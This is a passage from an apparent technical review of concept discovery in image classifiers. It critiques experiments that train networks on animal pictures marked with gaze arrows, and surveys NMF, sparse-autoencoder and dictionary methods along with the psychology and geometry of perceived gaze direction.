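| Plain picture | No | No | Baseline |
| Picture with random marks | No | No | Below the arrow and eye versions |
| Picture with gaze arrow | Yes | Yes | Over 20 per cent higher |
| Picture with eye marked | Yes | No | Highest |
| Plain picture plus numbers | Yes | Yes | No detectable gain |

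The main results count an answer as correct if it names either of the two animals. Newen and colleagues conclude that gaze direction and the eye are both meaningful concepts that help a network learn. The random marks are a sensible control, since they show that the improvement does not come from just any mark. The arrow and eye versions also did better with all five networks and at all three learning rates, so the improvement is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

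It is much less clear whether gaze direction caused the improvement. The arrow starts at the eye, so it shows where the eye is as well as where the animal is looking. A mark on the eye shows only its location, and it worked better. Even a mark close to the eye was enough. This suggests that the arrow and the mark may both have helped by directing the network to the animal's head, where the beak or muzzle is easiest to recognise, and that the arrow's direction may have contributed nothing.

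Two more versions of the pictures would help settle whether the arrows help by showing direction or only by pointing out the head. In one, the arrows would start at the eye but point in random directions. In the other, correct arrows would be in a corner of the picture, far from the animal. If the direction matters, the misdirected arrows should help less than the correct ones, and the arrows in the corner should still help somewhat. If the arrows only point out the head, the misdirected arrows should help as much as the correct ones, and the arrows in the corner should not help at all.

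There is independent evidence that a mark can work as a pointer, favouring one animal because of where it is placed, without conveying anything about gaze. Takatsuki and colleagues moved a red circle, which has no direction, across the duck-rabbit, and this changed which animal LLaVA named. The balance between patches favouring "bird" and patches favouring "rabbit" shifted roughly in step with the answer. The comparison is loose because LLaVA is not an ImageNet classifier and had not been trained on these marks.

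When Newen and colleagues used LIME to explain a network trained with arrows, the regions it highlighted for "badger" included the arrow. They take this as a sign that the network had learned to use gaze. But LIME can only highlight groups of pixels, so it could show "gaze" only because somebody had drawn it as an arrow. By their own argument, no highlighted region can capture an abstract concept. The experiment turned gaze into the kind of visible feature that existing methods can already find.

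The numbers were a better test of the abstract concept than the arrows, because they give the eye position and gaze direction without changing the picture. Newen and colleagues first trained the network on the ordinary task. They then attached the numbers to its internal summary of the image, just before the final layer, and trained a small additional network on the combination. Accuracy did not detectably improve. If gaze direction alone helped a network identify an animal, adding the numbers should have produced at least some of the gain that the arrows did.

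This failure does not show that gaze is useless to a classifier. Because the team varied gaze within each class, the gaze numbers alone are almost no help in identifying the animal. They become useful only when a network can combine them with what the picture shows at the relevant location. Just before the final layer it is probably too late for that, particularly in a ResNet, which by then has averaged its activations over all locations. An arrow, by contrast, is next to the beak or muzzle from the start, so the early layers can process them together. But this explanation again attributes the benefit of the marks to their location, so it gives little support to the claim that the direction itself helped.

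It is also unclear what the accuracy figures measure. Newen and colleagues write that they put the arrows into the training set, but they do not make clear whether the validation pictures had arrows. If those pictures were plain, the result is impressive, because the networks would have learned something from the marks that carried over to pictures without them. If they had arrows too, the networks simply had more information during the test. The picture in the LIME example does contain an arrow, but that picture could have come from the training set.

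Arrows in the validation pictures could have revealed the correct answer. Newen and colleagues obtained the same results when they accepted only one of the two animals as correct. If each picture had an arrow for that animal alone, the arrow would have indicated which of the two the network should name. Accepting either animal removes this advantage, though an arrow could still help the network find one of them.

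The dataset is small for such comparisons. The account of the experiments does not include the number of pictures the team held out for validation. If it was 40, a fifth of 200, a gain of 20 percentage points would be eight pictures. Repeating the training with other networks and learning rates does not solve this problem, because every run uses the same small collection.

RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Newen completed her doctorate, presented the work and claimed that eye and gaze information can significantly improve both interpretability and accuracy. The evidence for better interpretability is a few examples. After training with arrows, LIME's explanation for the badger included less of the area the badger shared with a pigeon, and Grad-CAM's maps for a fox and a bear overlapped less with the other animal. But training with arrows produces a different network, which may confuse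 the animals less. That alone could have improved the maps, even if the explanation methods became no better at conveying gaze.

Newen and colleagues posted the preprint in May 2025 and had not revised it by January 2026, when its record listed no journal or conference version. There seems to be no independent replication. Neither Agate nor Hu and colleagues cite the preprint in their 2026 work on ambiguous animal pictures.

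Even a large, well-controlled gain would leave a gap in the argument against automatic discovery, because discovery methods are meant to explain a network as it is, and training a network on arrows reveals little about what an ordinary classifier has learned from plain pictures. Agate came closer by changing a trained model's activations without retraining it. He added the features he had identified with rabbits to the activations that LLaVA's vision component passes to its language component. Before this, about 92 per cent of the captions for his duck-rabbit pictures described a duck. When he added the features strongly enough, a third of the captions described a rabbit and remained fluent. Agate did not compare this with adding random features, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and his features stood for whole animals rather than for gaze. The same procedure could be applied to gaze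 if someone first found a feature for it among the activations.

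## The case for internal activations: factorisation and sparse dictionaries

Agate found his duck and rabbit features by decomposing a network's activations, without first cutting the drawings into segments. Several discovery methods work this way.

Their main justification is that the activation at one location can contain information from elsewhere. In a convolutional network, each layer's windows widen the area that a vector depends on. After many layers, the vector at a fox's eye may depend on the muzzle, the ears and part of the background. Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, mix information faster. They divide the image into patches of a fixed size and compute a vector, called a token, for each patch. In every layer, components called attention heads compute a weighted average for each token,

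$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the image. Because $j$ runs over the whole image, a token in one corner can receive information from the opposite corner in a single layer.

ACE removes this context when it paints everything outside a segment grey. If a segment contains only an eye, its activation cannot depend on which side of the eye the muzzle is on. Passing the intact photograph through the network and then taking the vector at the eye avoids this problem, although the network may still not have encoded the direction of gaze in that vector.

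### Three methods without segmentation

At least three discovery methods that do not segment images were available when Newen and colleagues tested ACE.

The oldest is ICE, which Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) presented in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. It replaces ACE's segments with the positions of a feature map, the grid of vectors that a convolutional layer computes for an image. ICE passes $n$ whole images of one class through the network and takes the last feature map, which has $h \times w$ positions with $c$ numbers each. It stacks all these vectors into a matrix $V$ with $nhw$ rows and $c$ columns, and then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

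$$V = SP + U, \qquad S \ge 0, \quad P \ge 0,$$

with the remainder $U$ as small as possible. Each row of $P$ is a concept vector. Each row of $S$ gives the amount of every concept at one position in one image. This procedure is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

After the last feature map, many convolutional networks only average over the positions and apply a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$. The class score is then

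$$\text{score} = \bar{S} P W + \bar{U} W + b,$$

where the bars stand for averages over the positions. The importance of each concept is its entry in $PW$, which is the same for every image. ICE can also rebuild the activations from the concepts and pass them to the rest of the network, so an analyst can measure how often the prediction survives. ACE cannot do this because it throws segments away.

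Zhang and colleagues made this measurement for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 species of birds, with between 5 and 50 concepts per class. Principal component analysis (PCA) preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was the worst. In a separate experiment, people matched each highlighted concept to one of five candidates and described it in a word or two. Zhang and colleagues concluded that NMF gave the most interpretable concepts. Both comparisons used the k-means version to represent ACE, although it clustered positions in the feature map instead of image segments.

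*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) still uses parts of images, but without segmentation. It enlarges random crops to the normal input size, averages each crop's activations over its positions and applies NMF to the averages. Many modern classifiers are trained with crops, so a crop should resemble their training images more than a segment on a grey background does. A crop can also contain a whole head with its surroundings. In one example, a classifier had labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT attributed this mainly to the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants", the latter typical of people clearing snow.

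CRAFT can also split a concept that is hard to understand. It selects the 10 per cent of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. This could in principle divide a "fox head" concept into left-facing and right-facing heads, if the earlier layer separates them well enough.

Fel, Picard and colleagues criticise ICE for finding concepts tied to a position, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as different concepts. Their criticism does not seem to follow from ICE's equation, which describes the vectors from every position with the same matrix $P$. CRAFT's averaging discards the positions of the vectors within a crop, so information about how the parts of a head are arranged survives only if the individual vectors already contain it.

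The third alternative is MCD, the method from which HU-MCD borrowed its decomposition. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) applied sparse subspace clustering to the vectors from all positions of a feature map, without segments. They argue that a concept may need several dimensions. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022), a forerunner of MCD, illustrates this with pictures of basketball, where one-dimensional concepts from PCA did not include the ball. MCD also needed fewer concepts than one-dimensional methods to explain the same share of a prediction.

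All three methods find concepts without clustering pixels or needing a segmentation algorithm. The objection about pixels therefore applies only to how they display concepts, which all three do with crops or highlighted regions.

### One equation for clusters and dictionaries

These methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that they solve versions of a single problem called dictionary learning. Let $A$ be a matrix with $n$ activations as its rows, each with $d$ numbers. The aim is to approximate it by a product,

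$$A \approx ZD, \qquad \text{minimising} \quad \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\lVert a_i - \sum_{k=1}^{c} z_{ik} d_k \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

The $c$ rows $d_k$ of the dictionary $D$ are the concept vectors, or atoms. Each entry $z_{ik}$ of the code matrix $Z$ is the amount of atom $k$ in activation $i$. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the unsupervised methods "only differ in their constraints".

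| Method | Constraint on the codes $Z$ | Constraint on the dictionary $D$ | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | One entry per row is 1, the rest are 0 | None | An activation belongs to exactly one concept |
| PCA | None | Atoms are perpendicular and of length one | Amounts can be positive or negative |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative entries | No negative entries | Concepts add up but never cancel |
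| Sparse autoencoder | An encoder computes them, and at most $K$ per row are non-zero | None in the basic form | Each activation uses a few atoms from a large dictionary |

K-means is the case where each activation $i$ has only one non-zero code, a 1 for some atom $k$. The inner sum is then $d_k$ and the error is $\lVert a_i - d_k \rVert_2^2$. The best choice of $k$ is the nearest atom, so minimising the total error is the same as the k-means step in ACE, with the atoms as cluster centres.

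Because k-means assigns each activation to a single cluster, "fox" and "looking left" cannot both describe the same activation, and gaze direction can appear only as a subdivision of some other cluster. With NMF or a sparse autoencoder, "looking left" could have its own atom, active together with "fox" in one picture and with "duck" in another. PCA could represent both gaze directions with one atom, using positive amounts for left and negative amounts for right, but only if gaze accounted for enough of the variation between activations, because PCA selects the atoms that capture the most variance.

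However, Fel, Boutin and colleagues explain that PCA can overlook a feature that every image shares, such as the head in pictures of dogs. They compared the methods on ten ImageNet classes. For the classifier ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 with PCA, 0.57 with NMF and 0.66 with k-means. But PCA's concepts changed the most when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, with an instability score of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. NMF was a compromise, reconstructing the activations almost as well as PCA while finding much more consistent concepts.

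The equation does not specify how a method obtains $A$. In ACE the rows come from isolated segments, in CRAFT from crops, and in ICE from positions in intact images. Two methods with the same constraints may therefore find different concepts, and better constraints cannot restore information missing from $A$.

### Sparse autoencoders and concepts without a fixed appearance

ICE and CRAFT usually find a few dozen concepts for one class. A sparse autoencoder learns tens of thousands of atoms for a whole network, many more than the activations have dimensions. The motivation is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network encodes a very large number of features as nearly perpendicular directions, with only a few active at a time.

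Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used a standard version. It turns an activation $x$ into codes $f(x)$ and then back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms. Training minimises

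$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the sum of the codes, which pushes most of them to zero. This version does not fix a maximum number of active atoms. The weight $\lambda$ controls how few there are.

Stevens and colleagues trained such autoencoders, with 24,576 atoms each, on CLIP and on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels or text. One CLIP atom was active on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. These pictures share no outline or colour, so the atom plausibly represents a concept that goes beyond a type of image region. But it was also active on damaged metal in general, so it may partly represent a texture. The closest DINOv2 atom did not respond reliably to the same pictures. Whether a dictionary contains an abstract concept therefore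 depends on the network as well as the discovery method.

Researchers can also use a dictionary to test a concept by changing it, as Agate did with his rabbit features. Stevens and colleagues changed the codes of atoms associated with birds' markings, rebuilt the activations and passed them to a classifier. The predicted species changed as expected.

### The DINOv2 dictionary

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger range of concepts in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They learned a dictionary of 32,000 atoms for DINOv2 from 1.4 million ImageNet images. The version of DINOv2 they used computes 261 tokens per image, each with 768 numbers. There are 256 patch tokens, one summary token and four registers, which are extra tokens that do not belong to any location in the image.

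They solved the problem

$$\min_{Z, D} \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z \ge 0, \quad \lVert Z_i \rVert_0 \le 8, \quad D_k \in \operatorname{conv}(A).$$

The second condition allows each token at most eight active atoms. The last requires every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Fel, Wang and colleagues added this requirement because ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to produce different atoms each time they are trained. To make it practical, they summarised the activations with 128,000 cluster centres and built the atoms from those.

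The dictionary accounted for more than 88 per cent of the variance in the activations. This is a good approximation, but a property like gaze could be important to an observer and still contribute very little variance, so the dictionary might leave it out.

To see what the atoms are good for, Fel, Wang and colleagues trained linear models on DINOv2's activations for three tasks: classifying images, dividing them into labelled regions and estimating depth. If a linear model has weights $W$, its output is

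$$Y = A W^{\top} \approx Z (D W^{\top}),$$

so the importance of an atom for a given output is its average code multiplied by its entry in $D W^{\top}$. Classification used a wider range of atoms than the other two tasks. The 50 most important atoms for dividing images into regions were all active along the edges of objects.

The depth atoms are further evidence that a dictionary can contain more than object parts. Fel, Wang and colleagues altered images in five ways, for example by blurring them or distorting their perspective, and recorded how the 100 atoms most relevant to depth responded. The atoms fell into three main families: those that responded to converging lines and other signs of perspective, those that responded to shadows and gradual changes of light, and those that responded to transitions between fine and coarse detail. Many atoms responded to more than one of these cues.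 DINOv2 had learned these cues without any depth measurements.

Hundreds of atoms were active only on the registers and responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting, reflections of light through water, lens effects and artistic style. These atoms clearly show that automatic discovery can find more than groups of pixels, since a register has no location to highlight. They are still quite different from gaze, because blur and lighting can often be recognised from almost any part of a picture, whereas gaze depends on how the parts of one particular head are arranged.

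### "Elsewhere" concepts and misleading heatmaps

Fel, Wang and colleagues call some strange atoms in the dictionary "Elsewhere" concepts. These were among the three most important atoms for several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat. An Elsewhere atom for foxes is active on the patches around a fox but not on the fox itself. It becomes inactive when the fox is removed from the picture, so it is not simply a background detector. Fel, Wang and colleagues describe its meaning as "not the object, but the object exists".

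They tested this with a method called RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records the effect. For each location $i$, it computes

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\, g(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1 \,\big],$$

where $x \odot m$ is the image $x$ with some parts covered by a random mask $m$, and $g$ is the resulting activity of the atom. The value is the atom's average activity over all masks that leave location $i$ visible. With 8,000 masked versions per explanation, the animal consistently came out as the region that mattered most, even though the atom was active elsewhere.

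An ordinary heatmap of such an atom would therefore be misleading. It would highlight the grass and trees around the fox, and a reader might conclude that the network recognises foxes by their habitat. The heatmap shows where the atom is active, but not which parts of the image activate it. These can be different places because attention moves information between tokens.

Spreading information in this way may help the network. The classifier that Fel, Wang and colleagues trained uses the summary token and the average of all the patch tokens, so evidence for a fox counts wherever it is stored. They suggest that spreading the information also helps when part of the animal is hidden.

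ICE and MCD display a concept at the image location that corresponds to a vector's position in the feature map. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledged that this works only if the two locations match. They argued that vision transformers, too, learn to keep information local, but Elsewhere concepts are an exception, and an atom for gaze could be another. It might be active on the background in front of a fox's face, and a person who saw only the heatmap would probably call it "grass". RISE would correctly highlight the head but would not show which way the head was facing.

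### Does "left" mean gaze?

None of the concepts that Fel, Wang and colleagues describe is gaze direction or head direction. The closest candidates are pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions, with $D_i \approx -D_j$. Such pairs often have opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. Because the codes cannot be negative, a single atom cannot represent both ends of a scale, so the dictionary needs two. Another example is "left vs right", which is the form one would expect gaze to take.

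But "left" probably refers to the position of a patch in the picture. Three atoms that were active across the whole dataset indicated whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Linear models could also recover a token's exact position from DINOv2's activations through most of its layers. In the last layers, only a rough position remained, along two dimensions. Fel, Wang and colleagues list "left", "center" and "right" as spatial positions when they explain how a rabbit token's activation might be composed.

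Mirroring a photograph can move a fox to the other side of the picture as well as reverse its gaze, so it would not separate these two meanings. A better test would move the fox across the picture without turning it, then turn it without moving it. An atom for position should respond to the first change and an atom for gaze to the second.

The orientation of lines is also easy to confuse with gaze direction. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed striped patterns at 36 angles to several vision transformers and found sparse-autoencoder features that responded most strongly to particular angles. Their measure treats angles that differ by 180 degrees as equal, because a striped pattern looks the same after half a turn. For an angle $\theta$, it uses $e^{2i\theta}$, which is 1 at both 0 degrees (right) and 180 degrees (left). A feature of this kind could detect that a muzzle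 is horizontal, but not which way it points.

### Why an atom for gaze might go unnoticed

The dictionary may contain an atom for gaze even though none appears in the published examples. A sparse autoencoder does not name its atoms, so people have to interpret them. Stevens and colleagues did this by looking at the images on which an atom was most active and deciding what they had in common. If the top images for an atom were all foxes facing left, a person could easily call it "fox head" without noticing the direction. Someone who already suspected that the atom represented gaze could test this by comparing its activity on animals facing different ways.

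The autoencoder may also make gaze hard to find. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found that common designs tend to produce nearly perpendicular atoms, which limits how well they can extract correlated features. Left-facing and right-facing fox heads share most of their features, so their activations may be very similar. An autoencoder could then represent both with one "fox head" atom and lose the difference.

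Costa and colleagues proposed an autoencoder that chooses its atoms one at a time. After each choice, it subtracts that atom's contribution from what remains of the activation,

$$r^{(t)} = r^{(t-1)} - z_j d_j ,$$

and selects the next atom according to the new remainder $r^{(t)}$. Once it had accounted for the fox head, a small remaining difference in direction would be easier to pick up. Their main evidence comes from handwritten digits, however, which are much simpler than animals. The DINOv2 dictionary also suggests that the preference for perpendicular atoms is not absolute, since its atoms were more strongly correlated than random vectors would be.

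Fel, Wang and colleagues doubt that individual directions are the right way to describe DINOv2's concepts. They propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures. One mixture might place the token near "rabbit" among the animals, another near "brown" among the colours and another near "fluffy" among the textures. A concept would then be a region around a typical example, an idea they take partly from the theory of conceptual spaces. They report that mixtures of only ten typical points per image reconstructed the image's tokens with less error than their sparse autoencoder did, though they consider this evidence preliminary.

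If Fel, Wang and colleagues are right, the activations of a single layer do not determine a unique set of concepts. Different collections of mixtures can produce the same set of possible activations, so one decomposition might have a separate component for gaze while another spreads the same information over several. They suggest that attention weights and earlier layers could help decide between these decompositions, because they contain information about how the network built the activations.

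## What a representation of gaze direction has to capture

Nobody can recognise an atom or a subspace for gaze without knowing what it would have to represent. Portraits published in 1824 by the British scientist William Hyde Wollaston suggest that gaze depends on more than the eyes, so a segment containing both eyes would not be enough to determine it. He put the same pair of eyes into several versions of a face, and the eyes appear to look in a different direction when the nose points the other way. Psychologists call this the Wollaston illusion.

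### How the face changes the apparent gaze

*Quantifying the Wollaston Illusion* (Hecht, Siebrand and Thönes, 2020) measured the effect with the original drawings. Eighteen people sat in front of a screen and slid a pointer along a bar to where they thought the drawn face's gaze would cross it. They saw eleven versions of the face, all with the same irises and pupils, and their average judgements ranged from 1.25 degrees left to 18.79 degrees right.

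The irises and pupils alone appeared to look 1.49 degrees to the right, almost straight ahead. Adding the eye sockets increased the apparent angle to 10.51 degrees, and adding the eyebrows reduced it to 5.76. With a head outline turned to the right, the angle was 13.20 degrees, and adding a nose turned the same way increased it to 16.69. A program could reasonably outline the iris, the whole eye or the whole head as a segment, and people would see a different gaze direction in each.

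The direction of the head can even override that of the eyes when people judge gaze. In an experiment from Langton, Honeyman and Tessler's *The Influence of Head Contour and Nose Angle* (2004), 17 people saw photographed eyes for 140 milliseconds and judged whether the eyes were looking at them or to one side. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.68 with the eyes alone, 0.95 when the head pointed the same way as the eyes, and 0.21 when it pointed elsewhere. The last score is so far below 0.5 that the head must have systematically misled them. In further experiments, the outline of the head or the angle of the nose was enough to affect the judgements. Turning the pictures upside down removed the effect of the nose, which Langton and colleagues took as evidence that this effect depends on how the features of the face are arranged.

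Wollaston's drawings are unusual because the eyes stay the same while the head turns. When a real person turns her head but keeps looking at the same point, her irises move within the eye openings. *Dual-Route Model of the Effect of Head Orientation on Perceived Gaze Direction* (Otsuka, Mareschal and colleagues, 2014) reproduced this movement with synthetic faces. The 20 participants tended to judge the gaze as shifted away from the direction of the head, the opposite of Wollaston's effect. The error was larger when they saw only a strip around the eyes than when they saw the whole head. Otsuka and colleagues concluded that seeing the head pulls the apparent gaze back towards the head's direction, which corrects part of the error. On this account, the Wollaston illusion is a side effect of that correction.

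In *Inverting the Wollaston Illusion*, Hecht, Wilhelm and von Castell (2021) asked whether the eyes also affect the apparent direction of the head. They collected 36 usable sets of judgements on five of Wollaston's drawings and 36 on a computer-generated head. Between the two drawings that differed only in the nose, apparent gaze differed by 6.7 degrees and apparent head direction by 18.6 degrees. The 25 pictures of the computer-generated head combined five gaze directions with five head directions relative to the gaze, both ranging from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right. Participants judged gaze and head direction in separate blocks.

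The published equations use the head's angle relative to the gaze. If $g$ and $h$ are instead the true directions of gaze and head relative to the observer, the average results become

$$\hat g = 0.94 + 1.48\,g - 0.42\,h, \qquad \hat h = 0.68 + 0.15\,g + 0.75\,h ,$$

where $\hat g$ and $\hat h$ are the perceived directions in degrees. If the head turns 10 degrees to the right while the eyes stay on the observer, the gaze seems to move 4.2 degrees to the left. If the gaze moves 10 degrees to the right while the head stays still, the head seems to turn 1.5 degrees to the right. (The published weight of gaze on perceived head direction is 0.90, but this describes head and gaze turning together.) The reverse effect is therefore weak. It was pronounced only when head and gaze differed by 10 degrees, and the overall effect of gaze on the errors in judging the head was not statistically significant.

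The original illusion also varies with age. *Developmental trajectories of head and eye cue integration in gaze perception* (Otsuka, Watanabe and Clifford, 2026) reports the illusion in adults and in children aged 4 to 9, but no evidence of it in those aged 10 to 16. The average shift in adults ranged from 1.6 to 3.9 degrees across age groups. Human judgements show that both the eyes and the head matter, but not how a network should weight them. This variation also limits how precisely human labels can test a representation of gaze, although errors of a few degrees rarely matter for telling left from right.

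### The geometry of gaze

Geometry does determine the correct weights. *Eye-Head Coordination in 31 Space Shuttle Astronauts during Visual Target Acquisition* defines gaze as the position of the eyes in the head plus the position of the head in space. In the horizontal plane, this is a sum of two angles:

$$\theta_{\text{gaze}} = \theta_{\text{head}} + \theta_{\text{eye}} .$$

Let angles to the viewer's right be positive. If a head points 30 degrees to the left and the eyes are turned 20 degrees to the right relative to the head, the gaze points 10 degrees to the left ($-30 + 20 = -10$). Judging by the head alone would put the gaze 20 degrees too far to the left. A program that received only the eye segment could mistake the gaze for one to the right.

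If the head points 10 degrees to the right and the eyes are turned 20 degrees to the left relative to the head, the gaze is 10 degrees to the left, the same as when the head points straight ahead and the eyes are turned 10 degrees to the left. Infinitely many combinations of head and eye angles produce the same gaze shift (*Gaze Behavior in One-Handed Catching and Its Relation with Interceptive Performance*). A representation of gaze must give the same value for all of them, even though they look different.

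When the head and eyes also move up and down, the angles no longer simply add up. *A kinematic model for 3-D head-free gaze-shifts* uses one vector for the direction of the eye relative to the head and another for its direction in space. If $u$ is the eye's direction relative to the head and $R$ is the rotation that describes how the head is turned, the gaze vector is $Ru$. A vector of length one can also be written in terms of two angles, yaw $\psi$ (sideways) and pitch $\varphi$ (up and down). *EM-Net* (2024), which presents a network for estimating human gaze, uses

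$$(x, y, z) = (-\cos\varphi \sin\psi,\; -\sin\varphi,\; -\cos\varphi \cos\psi) .$$

When both angles are zero, this gives $(0, 0, -1)$, which points at the camera in the usual convention. Looking straight ahead is therefore represented by an ordinary value.

Ambivision uses a simpler definition. Newen and colleagues combine the eye's position in the picture, $e = (e_x, e_y)$, with the direction of the head, $d = (d_x, d_y)$, which has length one:

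$$g = e + \alpha d .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the length of the arrow that Newen and colleagues draw, and they choose it so that the arrow is easy to see. For an eye at $(120, 80)$, a head pointing left with $d = (-1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 40$, the arrow ends at $g = (80, 80)$. If the animal moves across the picture without turning, $g$ changes and $d$ stays the same, so $d$ represents direction, although Newen and colleagues call $g$ the gaze direction.

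Even $d$ omits the rotation of the eyes in the head, which the geometry requires, so the person in the example above would be labelled as looking in the direction the head is facing. This may matter less for animals. Hecht and colleagues note that the eyes of other primates, unlike human eyes, have evolved to hide gaze direction, so an annotator may have little besides the head to go by.

The lack of depth is more serious. In the picture plane, a head turned 5 degrees to the left and one turned 80 degrees to the left both have $d = (-1, 0)$. An animal that looks straight at the viewer gets $(0, 0)$, although $d$ should have length one. As a head turns from slightly left to slightly right, its label therefore jumps from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and then to $(1, 0)$. The zero would make sense if $d$ were the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional gaze vector, because these shrink towards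 zero as the head turns to face the viewer. Scaling every other vector to length one removes this gradual change.

### Six requirements

The illusion and the geometry suggest several properties that a representation of gaze direction should have. Some apply to any direction, and others only to animals in pictures.

- *A value*: every animal with a visible head is facing some way, so detecting that "gaze" is present says almost nothing. The representation has to indicate which way. Lee and colleagues note that methods differ in whether a concept takes a yes-or-no value, one of several categories or a number, and gaze needs at least categories and preferably a number.
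- *Continuity and wrap-around*: a small turn of the head should cause a small change in the representation. A single angle from 0 to 360 degrees fails this test, because 359 and 1 are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. If 0 is right, their average of 180 is left. The pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ avoids the problem.
- *Attachment to one animal*: in a picture of two foxes facing each other, "left" is true of one and false of the other.
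- *Invariance to species, position and style*: a duck and a fox can look the same way, and so can a photograph and a drawing. *ChildPlay* (2023), which deals with children's gaze, predicts gaze relative to the head for a similar reason: it depends mainly on head pose and eyes, and not on where the head is in the image.
- *Sensitivity to mirroring*: a mirror image reverses left and right but not up and down. The direction $(d_x, d_y)$ must therefore become $(-d_x, d_y)$. A representation that stays the same for every mirrored picture cannot tell left from right.
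- *Dependence on several parts*: the worked example needs both the head and the eyes. A detector that responds only to the tip of a muzzle might do well on ordinary photographs of foxes and still fail when the eyes turn away from the muzzle.

Invariance and sensitivity to mirroring can conflict in practice. People often add mirrored copies of pictures to an image network's training data so that it learns to recognise an animal facing either way. This helps the network name the animal but doesn't train it to preserve the direction the animal faces.

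### Regions, vectors and subspaces

The table uses these requirements to compare the forms a discovered concept can take. It assumes the best case, in which the network encodes gaze direction clearly and the discovery method finds it.

| Requirement | Region | One concept vector | Two opposed vectors | Two-dimensional subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value | No | Position between left and right | Position between left and right | Any direction in the picture plane |
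| Continuity and wrap-around | No | Continuous, but some directions coincide | Continuous, but some directions coincide | Yes |
| Attachment to one animal | Yes | If computed for that animal | If computed for that animal | If computed for that animal |
| Invariance to species, position and style | No | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Sensitivity to mirroring | The shape is mirrored, but has no direction value | The sign changes | The active vector changes | The horizontal coordinate changes sign |
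| Dependence on several parts | Can contain them | Possible | Possible | Possible |

An image region is a natural way to show which animal an explanation is about, but a person has to infer the gaze direction from it, for example from the silhouette of a head in profile.

A single concept vector can do more than its usual description suggests. Let $\theta$ be the direction in the picture plane, with 0 degrees for right, 90 for up and 180 for left. If the network encodes the horizontal part of the gaze along a unit vector $v$, and $a$ is the activation after subtracting the average, then

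$$a \cdot v = r \cos\theta ,$$

where $r$ is the strength of the encoding. The result is positive for right and negative for left. It cannot separate up from down, because $\cos\theta$ is zero for both. It also gives the same value for a fox looking up and to the left as for one looking down and to the left.

If amounts cannot be negative, two opposed vectors can represent the signed amount $r\cos\theta$, one with the amount $\max(0, r\cos\theta)$ and the other with $\max(0, -r\cos\theta)$. The "left vs right" pair in the DINOv2 dictionary would have this form if it concerned gaze. A second pair, for up and down, would be needed to cover the whole picture plane.

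A two-dimensional subspace covers the plane directly. Let $v$ and $w$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $w$ for the vertical part. The two coordinates are then

$$a \cdot v = r\cos\theta, \qquad a \cdot w = r\sin\theta ,$$

and together they determine $\theta$ without any jump. The length of this pair is

$$\sqrt{(r\cos\theta)^2 + (r\sin\theta)^2} = r ,$$

which is the same for every direction. HU-MCD, which measures only how much of an activation falls inside a subspace, could therefore find a perfect gaze subspace and still discard the direction. Reporting the two coordinates would solve this, but even they do not distinguish an animal looking at the viewer from one looking directly away, since neither gaze has a sideways or vertical part. That would take a third dimension.

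A vector or subspace does not by itself identify which animal it describes. Suppose a network encodes the gazes of two foxes facing each other as $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Averaging over the whole image gives $(0, 0)$, which is also Ambivision's label for looking straight ahead. A method therefore has to read the coordinates separately for each animal, for example from the locations the animal occupies, and regions would help with this.

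The entries marked "possible" depend on how the network computes its activations. A vector that separates left-facing from right-facing foxes may not do so for ducks. To test whether the vector depends on several parts, an experimenter could adapt Wollaston's method and change only the nose or only the eyes.

### Relations and objects that stand for ideas

Some abstract concepts need more than one animal's gaze. Whether fox A is looking at fox B depends on A's direction $d_A$ and on the positions $p_A$ and $p_B$ of both animals. In the picture plane, the quantity

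$$\frac{d_A \cdot (p_B - p_A)}{\lVert p_B - p_A \rVert}$$

is 1 if A looks exactly towards B and $-1$ if it looks exactly away. Swapping the foxes can change the answer, so a representation must also keep track of which fox is looking and which one is being looked at. A vector that merely indicates that the picture contains two foxes and a leftward gaze does not do this.

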